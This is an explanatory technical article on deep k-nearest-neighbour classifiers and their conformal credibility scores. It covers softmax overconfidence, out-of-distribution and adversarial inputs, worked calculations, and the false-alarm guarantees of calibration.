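# Deep k-nearest-neighbour classifiers and their conformal credibility scores

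## Why is a network's own confidence not enough to spot a strange input?

A deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN) classifies inputs using an already trained neural network. For each new input, it finds the training examples that the network processes most similarly and predicts a label from theirs. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, which should be low when the training data provides little support for the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced the method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* because an ordinary network's confidence in its answer can be high even for inputs unlike anything in its training data.

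### Layers, representations and softmax

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a picture of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. A deep neural network does this with a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training starts from random weights, runs labelled examples through the chain, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights of all layers to reduce that error.

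A layer's representation of an input is the vector it outputs for that input. In an image network, the early representations encode shapes and colours, later ones encode parts of objects, and the last ones contain little beyond the information that separates the classes. In Papernot and McDaniel's experiments, the first layers output tens of thousands of numbers per image.

Near the end of the chain stands one score per class, the logit. A final step, softmax, turns the scores z into numbers that behave like probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

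p(class j) = e^(z_j) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

A network with three classes, cat, dog and horse, might give a photo the scores 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest, 0.936, is the softmax confidence.

The three probabilities sum to one even if the photo shows a bicycle instead of an animal, because softmax has no share for "none of these". Softmax also uses only the gaps between the scores, so −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, and any hint that all three classes fit badly is lost. The exponential also magnifies the gaps. Doubling the scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.997.

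Low confidence is ambiguous because the softmax output can look the same for two kinds of input. Papernot and McDaniel point out that a network may give two classes equal probability either because the input lies between them, like a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or because nothing in the training data resembles the input and the network is extrapolating.

### Inputs from outside the training data

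An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then showed it images without any digits. Its softmax confidence averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on notMNIST, a set of letters in computer typefaces, but only 86% on the real digits it got wrong.

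Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost every input x, a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as x is multiplied by a growing factor α. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. Beyond some value of α, the scaled input stays in one region. The gaps between the class scores then grow linearly with α, and softmax confidence rises as it did with the doubled scores above. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that last region, which is a very weak condition.

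The scaling factor need not be large. When Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform noise, their MNIST network reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 1.5, and a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reached it at 28.1. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. But even when the scaled noise was clipped to the valid pixel range, four ordinarily trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%. Rescaling the softmax after training does not remove the effect, but changing the network's design can. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves this for adding an extra class.

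### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The change can be too subtle for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that random noise causes far fewer errors, even when it is much larger than the deliberate change.

Most attacks work within a perturbation bound, written ε. Usually, this means no pixel may change by more than ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, where ε = 16 is equivalent to about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. Another convention limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which depends on the changes to all pixels together.

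Tiny changes to many pixels can change a network's score substantially because their effects add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain this for a linear score in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If n pixels each shift by ε in whichever direction raises the score, and the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. For a digit image with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the score rises by 196 times the average weight size, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range.

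Four attacks return later under their short names:

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel once, by ε, in the direction that raises the network's error: x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error that training minimises.
- **BIM** (basic iterative method), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the image after each one so that it stays within ε.
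- **PGD** (projected gradient descent) is BIM from a random starting point within the bound; *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.
- **Carlini-Wagner**, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), fixes no ε and searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

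Softmax confidence gives little warning that an input has been altered to fool the network. Goodfellow and colleagues altered MNIST digits using FGSM at ε = 0.25, and one network they tested got 89.4% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The Carlini-Wagner attack lets an attacker set how far the wrong class's score should exceed the next-highest score, and so aim directly for high confidence.

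### How to judge a detector

A network's high confidence on strange inputs would not prevent detection if its confidence on ordinary inputs were reliably higher. A detector needs only a threshold and a score that ranks ordinary inputs above strange ones. It accepts inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. The pass rate, or the share of inputs accepted, should be high for clean inputs (unaltered inputs from the same source as the training data) and low for out-of-distribution and adversarial ones. Raising the threshold lowers the pass rate for both groups.

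A low pass rate on bad inputs doesn't by itself show that a detector is good, because a detector that rejects everything has a pass rate of zero. Suppose that detector A passes 95% of clean images and 30% of bad ones, while detector B passes 80% and 15%. Raising A's threshold until it also passes 80% of clean images might reduce its pass rate on bad ones to 10%, which is lower than B's. The comparison is fair only when both detectors have the same clean pass rate.

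Hein and colleagues fixed that rate at 95% and used softmax confidence as the score. Some of their results for ordinarily trained networks follow. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The adversarial images come from PGD, with ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

| Network trained on | Mean confidence on clean images | Bad inputs | Mean confidence on bad inputs | Pass rate of bad inputs |
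|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | Fashion-MNIST | 65.4% | 12.1% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | CIFAR-10 | 73.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | SVHN | 80.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | SVHN | 57.0% | 86.5% |
| MNIST | 99.1% | Adversarial digits | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | Adversarial photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The CIFAR-100 network has the lowest confidence on strange images, yet it misses more of them than any other network in the out-of-distribution rows. Its confidence is also low on many clean images, so the threshold must be low for 95% of them to pass. Comparing the raw confidence of two networks is therefore a poor way to tell which one detects strange images better. The threshold does not work against the adversarial images.

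Another common measure, the AUROC, covers all thresholds at once. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen clean input scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Softmax confidence does better by this measure than its averages suggest. The MNIST network that was 91% confident about noise and 92% confident about typeface letters reached an AUROC of 90% on the noise and 85% on the letters, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls softmax confidence a baseline that is not trivial to beat. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) put its AUROC at 75% to 99% across common image tests, and found that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically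 add only 1 to 5 points.

Pearce and colleagues also explain why confidence works as well as it does. Training tunes a network to detect the features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image mostly lacks those features or combines them oddly, which tends to weaken the final representation and so lower the confidence. The theorem about scaled-up inputs therefore describes real photographs poorly. With photographs, extrapolation causes fewer failures than overlap, where some strange images land among the training images in the last layer. No score computed from that layer alone can separate images that coincide there, but a score from an earlier layer might.

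An input falls below the softmax confidence threshold only if it lies closer to a boundary between classes than nearly all the training data. Softmax confidence therefore still misses inputs that are far from every training example but also far from any boundary. A score based on the training examples could catch them. Softmax confidence also fails on adversarial inputs, which Pearce and colleagues left out of their study. For the adversarial digits in the table, its AUROC was 36%, which means that the altered images usually received higher confidence than the clean ones.

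### Voting by nearest neighbours

K-nearest-neighbour classification is the oldest way to tie a prediction to training examples. It stores the labelled examples, finds the k closest to the new input and takes the majority label. Suppose two measurements describe each fruit, with lemons at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) and oranges at (4, 3), (5, 5) and (6, 5). A new fruit at (3, 2) has a lemon and an orange at distance 1.4 and another lemon at 2.0. With k = 3, the vote is two to one for lemon. The split is a sign of doubt, and anyone can trace it to particular fruits.

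Plain voting also misses a strange input when its neighbours all have the same label. A fruit at (40, 30) is unlike any on record, but its three nearest neighbours are all oranges, so the vote is unanimous even though they are more than 40 units away.

The result also depends on where one measures distance. Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows, so the natural place to measure is in a network's representations. But Goodfellow and colleagues had already pointed out that an adversarial image, which looks the same as the original to a person, ends up with the wrong class in the network's representation. It moves there gradually as it passes through the layers. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst show that as an image is made more adversarial, its neighbours switch to the wrong class at the output layer first and at the earliest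 layer last. Between those two points the layers disagree, and a method that uses all of them can detect the disagreement.

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed keeping the trained network as it is and changing only how it predicts. Its predictions come from the labels of the nearest training examples at every layer instead of the softmax output.

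## How does the procedure classify an input and score its credibility?

DkNN needs a trained network, the labelled training data, a much smaller set of labelled examples not used in training, and the number k of neighbours to look up at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel give the whole procedure in fifteen lines of pseudocode. Some steps run once, before the first prediction, and the rest run for every new input.

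### Storing and searching the representations

The procedure first runs every training example through the network once and stores each layer's output with the example's label. A network with l layers therefore yields l collections of vectors, each containing one vector per training example.

Papernot and McDaniel used small image networks. Those for the digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, have three convolutional layers, which apply the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, and a last layer that outputs one score per class. For GTSRB, a set of photographed traffic signs in 43 classes, they added a layer of 200 units before the last one. With one collection per layer, there are four collections for each digit dataset and five for GTSRB.

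DkNN skips the softmax and searches the last layer for neighbours in the same way as the other layers, so the network's own answer influences the result only through the neighbours found at that layer. These make up a quarter of all the neighbours for a digit and a fifth for a traffic sign.

When a new input arrives, it passes through the network too, and each layer again outputs a representation. At each layer, the procedure looks for the k training examples whose stored vectors are most similar to the new one. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

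cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (1, 2) and (2, 1) it is 0.8. For (1, 2) and (2, 4) it is 1, although the second vector is twice as long, because the cosine depends only on direction. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) point out in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that using the cosine is equivalent to using Euclidean distance after scaling every vector to length one.

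Comparing the new vector with every stored one would be slow when each has tens of thousands of entries. Papernot and McDaniel therefore use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket. They then compare the new vector only with those in matching buckets, which is faster but occasionally misses a true neighbour.

The procedure searches each layer independently. A training image may be a neighbour at only one layer or at all of them, and its label counts each time. With k = 75, the procedure collects 300 labels for a digit and 375 for a traffic sign. The labels found at layer λ form a multiset Ω_λ, a collection that keeps repeats but ignores order. The later steps use only these labels.

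### Counting the neighbours that disagree

The procedure now considers each possible label in turn. For an input x and a candidate label j, the nonconformity score is the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

The score ranges from 0, when every neighbour at every layer has the label j, to l × k, when none does. The neighbours do not depend on the candidate label, so one search per layer is enough to score all the labels.

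The number of disagreeing neighbours is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal. Early layers encode shapes and colours more than classes, so even an ordinary image can have neighbours there with several different labels. Papernot and McDaniel found that the number of different labels among the neighbours of clean images falls from the first layers to the last. Thirty disagreeing neighbours out of 300 might be typical for photographed house numbers, which vary in colour and lighting, but unusual for neatly centred handwritten digits.

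### Comparing the count with a calibration set

To find out which scores are typical, the procedure computes the same score, α(x, y), for each example in the calibration set, where y is the example's true label. The calibration set consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The procedure needs to compute these scores only once.

The calibration examples must not come from the training set. A training example is its own nearest neighbour at every layer, and the network has adjusted its weights to classify it correctly. Its nonconformity score would therefore tend to be lower than that of a comparable new example, and calibrating on such scores would make the credibility of ordinary new inputs too low.

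Papernot and McDaniel took their calibration sets from the test data and left those examples out of the evaluation. They used 750 examples each for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB, which has more classes. They chose these sizes and k = 75 by grid search. A larger calibration set allows finer comparisons but leaves fewer examples for training or testing. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the method for MNIST, they held out 75 images of each digit, which left 9,250 test images.

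The comparison comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that turns any measure of how unusual a labelled example is into a p-value. Its original form requires retraining the classifier for every new input, which would be far too slow for a neural network. DkNN uses the inductive form, which needs one trained classifier and a calibration set.

Each candidate label is treated as a hypothesis to test. If A is the collection of calibration scores and |A| their number, the conformal p-value of label j is the share of them that are at least as large as the new input's score:

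p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

A large p-value means that many calibration examples had no more support for their true label than x has for j. A p-value of 0 means that every calibration example had more support for its true label than x has for j. The guarantees these p-values provide depend on assumptions about the data, chiefly that the new input comes from the same source as the calibration set.

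The procedure then reads off three results:

- The **prediction** is the label with the largest p-value.
- The **credibility** is that largest p-value.
- The **confidence** is one minus the second-largest p-value. It has nothing to do with softmax confidence.

Ties with calibration scores are common, so it matters whether the p-value counts equal scores. The formula in Papernot and McDaniel's paper counts them, but Papernot and Frosst's plain-language account describes the p-value as the share of calibration scores "larger than" the new one. If half the calibration examples have a score of 0, a new input whose neighbours all agree has a credibility of 1 under the formula and 0.5 under the stricter wording. Credibility values from two implementations are comparable only if both treat equal scores the same way.

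### A worked example

Take a network with three layers, k = 5 and the classes A, B and C, so that each input has 15 neighbours. Suppose that 20 calibration examples have given nine scores of 0, four of 1, three of 2, two of 4, one of 7 and one of 9. Nine of the examples had neighbours that all shared their true label, while the worst had only six such neighbours out of 15. These scores fix the p-value for every possible nonconformity score:

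| Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 to 7 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 to 15 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure now receives three inputs: a clean image of class A, an image of class A altered to make the network classify it as B, and an image from a different source. In the table, 4A 1B means four neighbours labelled A and one labelled B.

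| | Clean | Attacked | Foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4A 1B | 4A 1B | 2A 2B 1C |
| Layer 2 | 5A | 2A 3B | 1A 2B 2C |
| Layer 3 | 5A | 5B | 2A 1B 2C |
| Score for A, B, C | 1, 14, 15 | 9, 6, 15 | 10, 10, 10 |
| p-value of A, B, C | 0.55, 0, 0 | 0.05, 0.10, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Prediction | A | B | none (three-way tie) |
| Credibility | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Confidence | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

For the clean image, 14 of the 15 neighbours have the label A, so the nonconformity score for A is 1. Eleven of the 20 calibration scores are 1 or higher, which gives a credibility of 0.55.

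Credibility is a rank among calibration examples, not the probability that the prediction is right, so an image with a single disagreeing neighbour can score this low. If new clean images have the same spread of scores as the calibration set, 45% of them have a credibility of 1, none falls between 0.55 and 1, and the average is about 0.64. Sitawarin and Wagner found a similar average on real digits. Their DkNN classified 98.83% of clean MNIST images correctly, but its mean credibility on them was 0.66, with about 55% of the images between 0.9 and 1.

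As the attacked image passes through the layers, its nearest neighbours shift from class A to class B, as in Papernot and Frosst's demonstration. B gets nine votes and A gets six, so DkNN wrongly predicts B, as the attacker intended. But only two calibration examples had six or more neighbours with a different label, so the prediction's credibility is 0.10.

For the foreign image, the labels are mixed at every layer and each class gets five votes. Each label therefore has ten disagreeing neighbours, more than any calibration example had, so all three p-values are 0. The formula doesn't break this tie, so a program would need its own rule for choosing a label. The confidence is still 1 because the second-largest p-value is 0. High confidence means only that the second-ranked label has little support, so it can occur even when, as here, the top label has no support.

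To reject inputs with DkNN, someone has to set a credibility threshold. A threshold of 0.15 accepts the clean image and rejects the attacked and foreign images. It would also reject the two calibration examples with scores of 7 and 9, so about 10% of ordinary inputs should fail it.

### Accuracy on clean inputs

Replacing the softmax output with neighbours' labels barely changed accuracy on clean images in three sets of experiments. One set comes from *AdvKNN*, for which Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) rebuilt DkNN with the same k in order to attack it.

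| Experiment | Dataset | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and McDaniel | MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Papernot and McDaniel | SVHN | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Papernot and McDaniel | GTSRB | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| Sitawarin and Wagner | MNIST | 99.24% | 98.83% |
| Li and colleagues | MNIST | 99.17% | 98.89% |
| Li and colleagues | SVHN | 89.93% | 90.35% |
| Li and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 91.22% | 90.28% |

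Where two groups used the same dataset, their results agree in direction, with DkNN slightly less accurate on MNIST and slightly more accurate on SVHN. On 9,250 MNIST images, a difference of 0.1 points is about nine images, and Sitawarin and Wagner's difference of 0.41 points is about 38. The largest loss in the table is almost a full point, on Fashion-MNIST.

DkNN can outperform the network whose representations it uses because their predictions sometimes differ. According to Papernot and Frosst, they typically differ on inputs where the network was wrong or uncertain. Changing the prediction on those inputs has a fair chance of improving it.

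Most of the accuracy comes from the learned representations. A nearest-neighbour vote on raw MNIST pixels reached only 95.74% in Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a vote at the last convolutional layer alone reached 98.98% on MNIST, 88.37% on SVHN and 89.87% on Fashion-MNIST. Using all the layers instead raised accuracy by about two percentage points on SVHN and 0.4 on Fashion-MNIST, and lowered it by 0.1 on MNIST. One good layer therefore gives nearly all the accuracy, and the main reason to search the others is the credibility score.

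### The prediction is a pooled vote

The p-values make the procedure look more elaborate than a vote, but its predictions are those of a vote. Let V_j be the number of neighbours labelled j over all layers, and let N = l × k be the total number of neighbours. Every neighbour either has the label j or does not, so

α(x, j) = N − V_j

The p-value of label j is then the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as its nonconformity score, N − V_j. Every label is compared with the same calibration scores, and a label with more votes has a lower nonconformity score, so its p-value is at least as large as that of a label with fewer votes. The label with the most votes therefore always has the largest p-value, though another label may share it.

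Li and colleagues write the prediction directly in this form. They add up each label's share of the neighbours across the layers and choose the label with the largest sum. Every layer supplies k neighbours, so this sum is V_j / k and the chosen label is the same. The open-source library scio, a collection of confidence scores, began at the French company Thales and became public in July 2025. In the documentation of its *DkNN* class, its developers also describe the original method as "equivalent to nearest neighbors class counting".

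The exception is a tie between p-values. Suppose A gets seven votes, B six and C two in the worked example. The nonconformity scores for A and B are 8 and 9, and no calibration score separates them, so both labels have a p-value of 0.05. A wins the vote, but the p-values alone do not favour it. Papernot and McDaniel remark that two classes rarely have identical p-values in practice. This is plausible for the winning label on ordinary inputs, where it usually has nearly all the votes. But when an input has more disagreement than any calibration example, all its labels tie at 0. Breaking ties by vote count removes the problem.

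### What calibration adds

Credibility depends on the neighbours only through the winning label's vote count, V_max:

credibility = share of calibration scores that are at least N − V_max

Credibility does not depend on how the losing votes are divided. In the worked example, an input with nine votes for B and six for A has the same credibility, 0.10, as an input with nine for B, three for A and three for C. Their confidences differ slightly, at 0.95 and 1 respectively, because the runner-up has fewer votes in the second case.

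A higher winning count never gives a lower credibility, so any detector that applies a threshold to credibility accepts and rejects the same inputs as one that applies a corresponding threshold to the winning count. In the example, a credibility threshold of 0.15 accepts exactly those inputs whose winning label has at least 11 of the 15 votes.

Calibration therefore cannot make DkNN better at separating ordinary inputs from strange ones, and it can make the ranking coarser. In the worked example, an input with seven votes for its winning class and another with six both have a credibility of 0.05. Calibration does give different networks a common scale. A limit of 11 votes out of 15 might suit one network but not another, whereas a credibility threshold of 0.15 is defined relative to each network's own calibration examples. With 750 calibration examples, the scale has steps of about 0.0013,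 compared with 0.05 in the worked example.

Confidence is usually high because the runner-up can have at most half of the votes, so its nonconformity score is at least N/2. Confidence can fall below 1 only if some calibration examples have scores that high, which means that at least half of their neighbours had the wrong label. In the worked example, just one calibration score is above 7.5, so no input can have a confidence below 0.95. With 300 neighbours, the runner-up's score is at least 150, which few calibration examples will reach if the network is accurate. Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs and focused their experiments on credibility.

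### When the classes differ

The equivalence with a vote depends on all labels sharing one calibration set. This matters when some classes are harder than others. Suppose that the 20 calibration scores divide by class as follows:

| Class | Calibration scores |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 |

An input with eight votes for A, six for B and one for C has nonconformity scores of 7 for A and 9 for B. With the shared calibration set, the p-values are 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B, so the procedure predicts A. If each label used only the calibration scores of its own class, the procedure would predict B, even though B has fewer votes. The p-value of A would be 0, because no calibration example of A had more than one disagreeing neighbour, and the p-value of B would be 0.14, because one of the seven calibration examples of B had nine.

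scio offers this class-by-class comparison as an option, switched off by default. It has a cost in precision. Sitawarin and Wagner's 750 MNIST examples would provide 75 for each digit, while Papernot and McDaniel's 850 GTSRB examples come to only about 20 per class on average, which limits the p-values to steps of about 0.05.

The drawback may be worth accepting when some classes are rare. A class with 50 training images can supply at most 50 of the 75 neighbours at each layer, so with four layers, even a perfect example of that class has at least 100 neighbours with other labels. If most calibration examples come from larger classes and have scores near 0, almost every input from the small class will have low credibility, even if it is typical of that class.

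### Contradictory layers and divided layers

Adding up the votes over all layers discards information about which layer each vote came from. In the worked example, the attacked image had the labels 4A 1B, 2A 3B and 5B, which makes six votes for A and nine for B. An ambiguous image with 2A 3B at every layer has the same totals, so it gets the same prediction, credibility and confidence.

The ambiguous image resembles both classes throughout the network, as a carelessly written digit might. For the attacked image, however, the first layer mostly supports A and the last supports only B, which suggests that the image's representation changed as it passed through the network. Papernot and McDaniel present such a change between lower and higher layers as the sign DkNN uses to detect a misprediction. But the nonconformity score only counts the lost votes, so it does not show whether support shifted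 between layers.

The order of the layers has no effect. If an input has five neighbours at each of three layers, and the five at each layer share a label, then the labels A, A, B from first layer to last give the same result as B, A, A, although adversarial examples typically produce the first pattern. Each layer has the same weight, so disagreement at an early layer, where some is normal, lowers the credibility as much as disagreement at the last layer, where it is unusual.

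Disagreement between layers still lowers the credibility. An input can reach the maximum number of votes only if every layer supports the same label, and an attack that succeeds only at the last layer leaves many votes with the original class. But a user who sees a credibility of 0.10 cannot tell which kind of disagreement caused it without checking the labels layer by layer.

scio has an option for scoring each layer separately and then combining the results, by default with their mean. This compares a layer's disagreement with what is normal for that layer, so a few mixed labels at the first layer need not count as heavily as the same number at the last. A mean still allows strong agreement at one layer to offset contradiction at another.

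### Close and distant neighbours

At each layer, DkNN uses distance only to select the k nearest training examples. Each of these neighbours then gets one vote, however close it is to the input. Sitawarin and Wagner make this observation about nearest-neighbour voting in general.

DkNN therefore has the same weakness as the plain vote in the fruit example, where a specimen far from all the others still had three oranges as its nearest neighbours. If an input is unlike anything in the training data but its nearest examples have the same label at every layer, its nonconformity score is 0 and its credibility is 1. DkNN flags strange inputs only to the extent that their neighbours' labels are mixed within a layer or differ between layers.

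Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a representation. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor drives the softmax confidence of a ReLU network towards 100%. In a ReLU network without offsets, this multiplies every representation by the same factor, so the directions, the neighbours and the credibility stay the same. With offsets, the directions can change at first, but once the scaled input stays in one linear region, each representation normally approaches a fixed direction and its neighbours stop changing. Credibility need not rise towards 1 as softmax confidence does, but it will stay at 1 if the final neighbours all agree. Euclidean distance, which is scio's default, can select different neighbours for such an input, but a vote among them would still ignore how far away they are. To take this into account, a method has to include the distances in the score, as some of DkNN's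 successors do.

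## What does a credibility score guarantee?

DkNN's credibility score guarantees a limit on false alarms. A user who rejects every input with a credibility of 0.1 or less will reject at most about 10% of ordinary inputs, however good or bad the network is. The score doesn't guarantee how many strange inputs the user will catch, and it isn't the probability that a prediction is right.

### Where the two scores come from

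Credibility and confidence are older than DkNN. Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk defined both in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (1999) for support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap. Their method improved on one from Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (1998). It tests a label by adding the new example, with that label, to the training data and retraining the classifier. Training gives each example a weight, which is zero for examples well away from the boundary between the classes and larger for those that are hard to fit. The label's p-value is the share of examples whose weight is at least as large as the new example's.

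Saunders and colleagues intended users to read the two scores together. High confidence with low credibility means that every other label fits badly, but the example looks odd even with the label the classifier chose. They suggested rejecting predictions with low credibility, and setting the threshold higher where mistakes are more serious. In one test, their classifier separated handwritten eights from other digits and got three out of 100 wrong. Its confidence in those three predictions was 95%, 96% and 99%, but their credibility was only 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%.

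Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, replaced the retraining with a calibration set. Their method predicts a range for a number, such as a house price, and they proved a limit on how often the range misses. They tested it on Boston house prices, using 99 calibration examples and 100 splits of the data. With one version of the underlying regression, ranges designed to contain the true price at least 90%, 95% and 99% of the time contained it 93.6%, 97.4% and 99.3% of the time. DkNN uses the same construction for labels, so nearly the same proof applies.

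### The rank argument

The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Examples drawn independently from the same distribution satisfy this assumption.

Adding the new example's nonconformity score, computed with its true label, to the n calibration scores gives n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, each of these is equally likely to be the new example's. Let R be the number of these scores that are at least as large as the new example's, including its own. If the new example's score is strictly the largest, R is 1.

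Suppose that the enlarged collection is 9, 5, 2, 0 and 0. Depending on which score belongs to the new example, R is 1, 2, 3, 5 or 5. The probability that R is at most 2 is therefore 2/5. The probability that R is at most 4 is only 3/5, because the tie between the zeros means that R is never 4. Whatever the scores are, at most r of them can give an R of r or less, so

P(R ≤ r) ≤ r / (n + 1)

The usual conformal p-value is R / (n + 1). This inequality implies that the true label's p-value is at or below t with probability at most t.

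The argument requires no assumption about the network. Papadopoulos and colleagues allow each score to depend only on the example itself, the training set, and the calibration and new examples taken together without regard to order. DkNN meets this condition because it looks up every example in the same fixed store of training representations. Choosing k to lower the calibration scores would violate the condition, because those scores would then tend to be lower than the score of a comparable new input.

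The training data need not come from the same source as the new inputs, because in the proof the training set is fixed and the new example is compared only with the calibration set. If the calibration examples came from a different source than the training data, ordinary inputs would be those from the calibration source.

### The limit for DkNN's own formula

Papernot and McDaniel's formula leaves the new example out of both counts, so their p-value is (R − 1) / n. It is at or below t when R is at most nt + 1, which gives a slightly weaker limit:

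P(p_y(x) ≤ t) ≤ (⌊nt⌋ + 1) / (n + 1)

Here y is the true label and ⌊nt⌋ is nt rounded down to a whole number. With 750 calibration examples and t = 0.1, the limit is 76/751, or 10.12%, so the missing "+1" raises it by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the worked example, which has 20 calibration examples, the limit would be 3/21, or 14.3%. The omission also allows p-values of exactly 0, which might look like proof that a label is wrong. But with 750 calibration examples, the true label of an ordinary input has a probability of up to 1/751 of getting a p-value of 0.

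These limits concern the true label, which nobody knows when a new input arrives. But credibility is the largest p-value over all labels, so it is never lower than the true label's p-value. If an ordinary input has a credibility of t or less, its true label must also have a p-value of t or less. The share of ordinary inputs rejected at threshold t therefore has the same limit, even when DkNN misclassifies some of them.

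The actual share can be much smaller if the classifier makes many mistakes. DkNN classified 90.9% of SVHN images correctly, so the true label should lose the vote for about 9% of the calibration examples. In those examples, at least half of the neighbours have other labels, so the true label's nonconformity score is at least 150 out of 300. If the winning label for a new input has at least half of the neighbours, its score is at most 150, so its credibility is about 0.09 or more. A threshold of 0.05 on SVHN would therefore reject only inputs for which no label has a majority.

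### What a threshold of 0.1 costs on MNIST

In Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST experiment, rejecting images with a credibility below 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%, a level they call very low for MNIST.

The lower figure makes sense if rejected images count as errors. In that case, the threshold rejected 7.68% of the test images despite correct DkNN classifications, and may also have rejected some or all of the 1.17% that DkNN misclassified. It therefore rejected between 7.7% and 8.9% of the 9,250 test images, or roughly 710 to 820, which is below the limit of 10.12%.

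The loss of accuracy is therefore about what should be expected at this threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would reject at most about 1.1% of clean images, but lower thresholds also let more strange inputs through, and some of Sitawarin and Wagner's attacked images passed even at 0.1.

The calibration set is not perfectly exchangeable with the test images, because it contains exactly 75 images of each digit and the digits are not equally common in the MNIST test data. Their proportions are close enough to equal that this should change the rejection rate only slightly.

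### Why so many clean images score near 1

Without ties between scores, the p-values of true labels would be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% would lie between 0.9 and 1. Yet about 55% of Sitawarin and Wagner's clean images had a credibility in that range.

Tied scores can explain this. Many ordinary digits probably have neighbours that all share their label, which gives them a nonconformity score of 0 and a credibility of 1. If 55% of clean images had a credibility of 1 and the rest all had different nonconformity scores, the credibilities of the rest would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.45. The mean over all images would be 0.65, close to the measured 0.66.

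Saunders and colleagues' method could also produce ties at the highest p-value. In their "ideal" case, the new example lies well away from the boundary, so its weight is zero and its p-value is 1.

The limit on false alarms still holds when there are ties, provided that the p-value counts equal scores as well as larger ones. Papernot and Frosst's wording counts only larger scores, so it lacks this guarantee. With that wording, every ordinary input in the worked example would have a p-value of at most 0.55, although the guarantee allows this for only about 55% of them.

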